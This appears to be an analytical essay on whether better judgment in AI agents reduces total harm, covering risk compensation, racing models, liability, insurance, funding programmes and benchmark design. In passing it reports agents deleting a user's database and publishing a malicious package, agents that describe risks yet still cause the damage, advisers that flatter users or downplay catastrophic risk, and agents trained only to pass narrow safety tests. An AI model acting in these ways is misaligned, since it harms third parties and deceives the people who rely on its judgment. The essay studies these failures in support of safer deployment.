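Suppose agents take a million actions a month, and one action in 10,000 causes an accident that costs $1,000 on average. That makes 100 accidents and $100,000 of damage. Better judgment then cuts the accident rate tenfold, to one in 100,000. People respond by having agents take four times as many actions, and by letting them work on more valuable systems, where the average accident costs three times as much. The monthly damage becomes:

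4,000,000 × (1/100,000) × $3,000 = $120,000

Accidents have fallen to 40 a month, but expected damage has risen by 20 per cent. A company that counted only accidents would wrongly think its agents had become much less dangerous.

In general, if the accident rate falls by a factor of *s*, the number of actions grows by a factor of *k* and the average damage grows by a factor of *m*, then:

New damage / old damage = (*k* × *m*) / *s*

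The two sides balance when *k* × *m* equals *s*. Here *k* × *m* is 12 and *s* is only 10.

| Response to a tenfold fall in accidents per action | Actions | Damage per accident | Total damage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | × 1 | × 1 | 10% |
| More actions on the same systems | × 4 | × 1 | 40% |
| More actions, somewhat higher stakes | × 4 | × 2.5 | 100% |
| More actions, much higher stakes | × 4 | × 3 | 120% |

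People who compare damage with past levels may blame better judgment for growth that would have happened anyway. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled from late 2025 to mid-2026. If the number of actions in the example would have doubled without better judgment, damage would have reached $200,000 a month. Better judgment would then have prevented $80,000 of damage a month, even though the total rose.

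Claude Code's auto mode gives a rough idea of how far bolder use offsets gains in safety, because its users gained safety and gave up supervision at the same time. In the flagged sessions mentioned earlier, serious unintended harm was about 60 per cent less common in auto mode than with manual approval. Anthropic also says that business users who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more finished code changes. If the difference in harm held for all sessions, and risk grew in proportion to output, total harm would still have fallen by about half. Both assumptions are generous, since people chose their own mode and nobody has published rates for unflagged sessions. Still, bolder use seems much more likely to have offset part of the safety gain than all of it.

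### Rivals who race

Competition can make the response larger, because each state has to consider what the other will do with a safer technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause the disaster. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster, but how much they mind losing depends on the enmity between them.

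Making the powerful version safer lowers the risk each time somebody deploys it, but it also gives states more reason to deploy it when they would otherwise have chosen the weaker version or waited. In one example with fairly low enmity, the weaker version has a 5 per cent risk of disaster per attempt, and evenly matched rivals choose it when the powerful version's risk is above about 20 per cent. Their race then ends in disaster about 9 per cent of the time under these assumptions.

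Suppose safety research then cuts the powerful version's risk from 22 to 18 per cent. Both rivals switch to that version, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 19 per cent. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8 per cent just to make the race as safe as it was before they started.

Higher enmity makes the race more dangerous overall but safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals already deploy the most powerful version they have, so a safety improvement can't make them bolder. Stafford and colleagues found the same pattern when they added more competitors, and when a disaster mainly harmed the state that caused it.

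The model concerns states and military advantage and assumes that both sides know the risks exactly, but its logic may still apply to AI companies. A company that releases its strongest agent as soon as it can resembles a bitter rival in the model, so better judgment in that agent should reduce harm. The danger is greater for AI systems that companies are only just holding back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and a modest improvement in how such a system behaves could be enough to justify a wide release.

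Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety methods until the methods reduce risk substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states prefer it. Waiting would be a poor policy for AI agents already in wide use, because they would keep causing accidents in the meantime. Improving the less powerful version suits AI better, because a careful agent without hacking skills could do much of the work that might otherwise go to a more dangerous one.

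### Benefits of boldness and limits on stakes

Counting only the damage leaves out the benefits of bolder use. If each action in the example is worth $1, the agents' monthly output rises from $1 million to $4 million, while the damage rises by only $20,000. A company that pays for its own accidents would be right to accept that trade. Economists make the same point about drivers, who may reasonably give up some of a safer car's protection to arrive sooner.

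The argument is much weaker when other people bear the damage, because the company has too little reason to be cautious. It also fails for a catastrophe that nobody could repair or compensate for. The average of $3,000 could include a tiny chance of an enormous loss, and extra output from ordinary office work wouldn't justify accepting that risk.

Limiting the stakes would keep many of these benefits. If companies let agents take four times as many actions but kept them on the same systems, damage in the example would fall by 60 per cent. The number of actions would have to grow tenfold to cancel the safety gain. Companies could limit the stakes simply by keeping backups where the agent has no permission to delete them, or more strictly by withholding a destructive skill.

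Anthropic already applies some limits of this kind. Auto mode's checks should never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also urged its Mythos Preview partners not to use the model where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm.

However, advice and adjustable settings may not keep stakes low. People who switch off permission checks to save time could remove other limits for the same reason, and a long run without accidents would make a limit look unnecessary. Keeping stakes low also means giving up the most valuable uses, so some people would profit from raising the limit. A limit on stakes can therefore stop bolder action from offsetting the safety gained from better forecasts, but only if those people can't raise it by themselves.

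### An experiment on trust

Existing data can't separate the effect of better judgment from the effect of greater skill. A large company could separate them with an experiment like the one in Munich. It would randomly give each team one of two equally skilled versions of an agent, one of which caused a tenth as many accidents as the other. It would tell only half of the teams in each group how careful their version was.

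Over the following months, the company would record how many actions each team delegated, which systems it opened to the agent, how often anyone intervened and what damage resulted. If the teams using the careful version increased *k* × *m* more than tenfold relative to the others, better judgment would have backfired. Any smaller increase would preserve some of the safety gain. Comparing informed with uninformed teams would show whether people respond to the agent's conduct or to claims about it. Severe accidents would be too rare to count, so the company would need decoys, such as fake customer databases that an agent could delete without harm.

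Testing the agents themselves would be cheaper. Researchers could give one agent the same tasks and the same limit on risk, vary only the accuracy of its forecasts, and measure the actual rate of damage in a sandbox. If damage rose towards the limit as the forecasts improved, the agent would be compensating by acting more boldly. Repeating the test with a penalty for each unit of damage instead of a limit would show whether the penalty prevents this compensation.

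Anthropic may already have useful data. Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026, while large business customers still had to opt in. Comparing how each group's habits changed around that date would reduce the bias from people choosing their own mode, although the groups differ in other ways. The comparison would need data on the number of actions, the value of the systems involved and the severity of any harm across all sessions, including those no safety system flagged.

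## Who would pay for judgment

A careful agent costs more than a careless one. Its developer has to train and test it, and its owner has to pay for extra computing and wait while it checks things. Many of the people it protects may have no connection to the developer or the owner.

Suppose a careful agent costs a company an extra $50 a month and prevents $200 of damage a month on average. Of that damage, $20 would have fallen on the company and $180 on other people. The careful agent leaves everyone together $150 better off but the company $30 worse off, so the company chooses the careless one. If *q* is the share of other people's losses that the company has to make good, the company gains from paying for care only when:

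own losses prevented + *q* × others' losses prevented > extra cost

Here, *q* has to be above 1/6, or about 17 per cent, but without outside pressure it is close to zero. Markets should therefore supply plenty of forecasting that earns money, some of the reliability customers can see, and little of the restraint that protects outsiders.

### Forecasts that earn money

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, notes that forecasting has transformed finance and sports, while people who make major decisions in national security and public health often rely on intuition. A trader can profit from a good forecast within hours, but a health ministry can't make money by preventing an epidemic.

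Recent experience fits this. A company, Cassi AI, built the best forecasting system in ForecastBench's July 2026 results, and another company, Good Judgment, sells human forecasts. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on how automated research will change tools for finding out what is true, says investors are probably already interested enough in AI forecasting.

Firms pay for forecasts they can profit from, so demand may not produce the forecasts a reckless agent lacks. Many more firms would pay to know next month's wheat price than to know whether their agent's next command will overload somebody else's server.

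### Reliability that customers notice

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* predicts that AI companies will fix obvious errors without help, such as models inventing academic papers and court cases, because customers won't tolerate them. It also predicts that many subtler errors and biases will survive because they don't hurt sales.

Agents' accidents divide in much the same way. When Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, he noticed and complained in public, and the company's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test and live databases apart. Rare losses put less pressure on a seller. If an agent destroys something important once in 1,000 tasks, and a typical customer gives it 500 tasks a year, about 61 per cent of customers will see no loss that year. With an agent ten times as careful, 95 per cent will see none. Few customers could tell from their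 own experience which agent was more careful, though all of them would notice which one worked faster.

Business users of Claude Code have adopted its auto mode, which spares them from approving every step, but many people switch permission checks off altogether. Demand for reliability seems to depend on whether a safeguard saves customers time or slows them down.

### Restraint that protects other people

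Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published. If a customer's agent published one, the customer might get the finished task and never hear about the damage. No shopper comparing that agent with one that caused no such damage would see the difference in the price or the results.

AI companies have still paid for some restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, paused training and added expensive monitoring. These substantial sacrifices are evidence that companies care about more than sales. But the sacrifices came after failed tests and security incidents, and depended on a few executives' decisions. The same executives have since asked rivals to accept common limits, which suggests they don't expect competition to reward a company for holding back alone.

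### Whether outside money makes a difference

If companies will build something anyway, a charity or government that pays for it may achieve very little. Forethought accepts much of this objection in the second appendix to its proposal. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities. If a charity funds a tool, companies may do less of the same work themselves, so that progress returns to its old path once the charity stops paying. Automation could later make the work almost free to repeat, and a new generation of models could make it useless, as deep learning did to older translation software.

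Forethought still thinks funding can make a difference. Markets may take a year or two to adjust, and people may need the tool most during that time. Funders can also choose work that companies have little reason to do, or that is slow to automate because it needs human input. A successful demonstration might then persuade companies to invest.

A commenter on the proposal argued that prediction and negotiation tools would mostly appear by default, because politicians and business leaders want better predictions and companies would pay for help negotiating mergers. The commenter thought about 5 per cent of people working on existential risk should concentrate on AI applications, instead of Forethought's 30 per cent, and that most of them should work on automating AI safety research, where companies have less incentive. One of the proposal's writers replied that building a tool sooner can be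 worthwhile even if somebody would have built it eventually. The writer added that the commenter's argument also applies to safety research, since whoever is winning the race to build AI has an obvious interest in it.

The commenter is probably right about forecasting, since AI systems already match the best human forecasters, and companies are selling the results. The reply about safety research is weaker when applied to reckless agents. A leading company wants to avoid losing control of its own AI, but it has much less to lose if that AI causes an accident on a stranger's network. Outside money should therefore achieve the most when it funds work on restraint that protects third parties, because it would displace little private spending.

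*AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI does most of the research. Anyone willing to spend enough on computing could then build strong reasoning tools quickly. Three obstacles would matter more than writing the software: getting enough computing power, getting users to trust the right tools, and telling good answers from bad ones. Forecasts can be checked against events, but it is much harder to judge an attempt to clarify a difficult concept. People can label answers as good or bad, though human work becomes relatively more expensive as everything else is automated.

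This is a good reason for funders not to spend much on software that a better model could write next year. Forethought suggests collecting data now that takes human time to produce, such as judgments about what wise decisions look like. For agents, a funder could pay companies to record near misses and what the lost or threatened files turned out to be worth. Even a very capable AI system can't quickly find out whether a company will need its old customer records months later.

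### Who is paying now

Four programmes show how much money the idea has attracted, though only part of it goes to agents' own judgment.

| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero | US$30 million at launch, then up to C$300 million | A predictor without goals that can check agents |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million, ending in 2027 | Mathematical tools to verify software and control systems |
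| Coefficient Giving's call for proposals | US$8–10 million planned | AI for forecasting and sound reasoning |
| Future of Life Foundation fellowship | US$25,000–50,000 a person for 12 weeks in 2025 | Pilot tools for reasoning and coordination |

LawZero is the closest thing to a large programme for building foresight before capability. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Bengio expected the first $30 million to last about 18 months. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, and in September Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's announcement (2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself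 from market and government pressure. It now depends heavily on two governments, but they are probably better placed than customers to pay for protecting outsiders.

Britain's programme has moved away from controlling what agents do. It belongs to ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann, the programme's director, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement had become less likely, and the programme had moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, because AI had advanced faster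 than expected.

The new tools could still help contain a reckless agent. Ammann wants them to express limits such as a maximum chance of harm compared with doing nothing, which is close to what a careful agent should consider. But most of the money now goes to proving that software is sound, which protects people from bad judgment without improving that judgment.

Funding for forecasting and reasoning tools has been less steady. Coefficient Giving planned grants of $100,000 to $1 million each. It recognised that they might speed up AI capabilities, but thought the net effect was more likely to be positive because the sums were modest and would fund particular uses rather than better underlying models. In February 2026 it began winding down its Forecasting Fund, and it now expects to support fewer projects than it had announced. QURI, a small non-profit that made tools for reasoning about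 uncertainty, is also stopping most of its work. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, the organisation says in a reply that two funders interested in such work had both "closed fairly quickly".

More money may be coming. EA Funds expects a lot of new philanthropic money and is starting a Transformative AI Fund, which will support forecasting alongside its main work on AI safety and governance. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* repeats a promise to invest at least $1 billion in a year, though that sum covers curing diseases, jobs and other programmes as well as "AI resilience". Britain will give its AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute tests models, so some of this money could pay for measuring judgment.

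The four programmes in the table add up to roughly US$330 million over several years, if LawZero receives the full amount. According to the Government of Canada (2025), the Canadian AI company Cohere has a C$725 million project to expand its computing power, which is more than twice LawZero's new funding. The government contributed C$240 million (*Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. The four programmes' multi-year total is about a thousandth of that.

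That comparison is rough, because much of the computing runs existing models for customers and the $330 million leaves out what AI companies spend on safety. Still, moving 1 per cent of those four companies' capital budgets towards judgment would provide about nine times as much money as all four programmes. A small grant that changes how a large company spends its money could therefore achieve more than one that tries to replace that spending.

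Governments have also tried to create a private market. The Alignment Project, which Canada joined in 2025 as a partner of the United Kingdom, offers grants of up to C$1.8 million and access to computing. The Government of Canada (2025) says the project will also bring in private venture capital for commercial alignment products. Investors will want paying customers, so their money is more likely to produce reliable agents than agents that protect people other than the customer.

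### Making operators pay for side effects

Liability raises *q*, the share of other people's losses that a company has to cover. With the numbers above, the company would buy the careful agent if courts made it pay for just over a sixth of the damage its agent did to others.

Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. A well-known American test, from the judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. The careful agent costs $50 a month and prevents $200 of damage, so a company that refused to use it would be negligent. The test is hard to apply when nobody has measured how much damage different agents do. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. The court therefore doesn't need to decide which precautions were reasonable, and the company has a reason to look for the cheapest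 effective one.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive takes the strict approach for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and holds producers liable for defects even without proof of negligence. But it compensates only individuals, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. The company with the deleted customer records would have to rely on its contract with the agent's seller or on other law.

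Liability works poorly when victims can't trace the damage to a particular agent. It also fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns, as it could in a catastrophe. A firm worth $1 million that causes $100 million of damage can pay at most 1 per cent of it, far below the threshold in the example. A tax on risky agents or a subsidy for careful ones wouldn't require tracing each accident, and Forethought lists both as ways to favour safer approaches to building AI. But the government would have to know before any accident which agents were careful.

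Insurance can help with rare losses because an insurer sees many customers. One customer with 500 tasks a year learns little about an agent's accident rate. An insurer with 1,000 such customers sees 500,000 tasks, and would see about 500 losses if they all used the careless agent, or about 50 if they used one ten times as careful. If each loss costs $10,000, the expected yearly cost per customer is $5,000 with the careless agent and $500 with the careful one. The insurer can therefore offer a large discount for using the careful agent, and customers can see on every bill how much money better judgment saves them.

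The discount reflects damage to outsiders only if the law makes the customer liable for it. Insured customers may also take less care, so insurers usually make them pay part of each loss. A harder problem is that thousands of customers may use the same model, so a single flaw could make all their agents do the same damage in the same week. An insurer might refuse to cover those losses or limit its payout, even though they are the losses for which good judgment matters most.

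Large buyers could act sooner than courts. A government that buys agents for its own offices could require sellers to report how often their agents damage things outside the task, and to test this with decoys such as fake databases. It also has a reason to care about harm to third parties, since many of them are its citizens. A seller that builds a more careful agent to win a large contract may then offer it to everyone, though it could also keep a faster, less careful version for customers who prefer that.

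Audits can supply the evidence that courts, insurers and buyers need. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

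As reported, they don't set any standard for judgment. They cover how a company organises and checks itself, and a company with excellent internal controls could still sell an agent that gives little weight to side effects. The January standards could change this by requiring companies to measure how often their agents cause damage outside a task, and auditors could then check the figures. If auditors only check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, the audits will reveal little about judgment, because those frameworks don't require models to reach any particular level of it.

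### Benchmarks, prizes and the appearance of wisdom

A public benchmark is much cheaper than any of these programmes. By the rule used earlier, it takes about 3,000 runs without a failure to show that an agent probably causes a loss in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If each run cost $5 in computing, testing a model would cost $15,000. Coefficient Giving hopes that public, regularly updated results will start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on whatever the tests measure. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money should concentrate on evaluating tools and leave large companies to build them.

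Prizes have a similar advantage, since the sponsor pays only for success. The sponsor also needs a reliable way to recognise success, so prizes suit forecasting better than wise advice. A panel that judges written advice may reward the entry that sounds wisest. Forethought warns of the same problem in training, where rewarding answers people find helpful can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate.

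Companies would have a strong incentive to exploit this. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines AI advisers that help people and governments agree on how to handle dangerous technology. He worries about "truth-washing", in which many groups say their AI is truthful and people can't easily tell which ones deserve trust. He also expects AI companies to be tempted to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks, and fears that advisers will flatter users with convincing arguments for what they already believe.

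False claims can last a long time once people rely on a product. Forethought describes how a mediocre tool that arrives early could gain users' trust, recommend itself over its rivals, and remain dominant after better tools appear. Forethought proposes making tools open enough for outsiders to inspect how they work and measure what they do.

A company selling agents could make false claims about judgment in the same way. Its agent might explain every risk thoughtfully and still delete the backup. In the tests described at the start, agents almost always identified risky kinds of action but seldom avoided them, so they would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark based on what they wrote.

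A better benchmark would put an irreplaceable folder in the middle of an ordinary task and record what happens to it. The organisers would take off points for needless questions as well as damage, change the tasks often, and take no money from the companies they rank. Developers could still train their agents to protect folders and little else, so some tasks should involve harms that weren't in earlier rounds. Even then, 3,000 runs would be too few to distinguish an agent that wrecks a network once in ten million tasks from one that never does. Sellers therefore shouldn't be able to cite a top score as evidence that their agent is safe to put in charge of a network.
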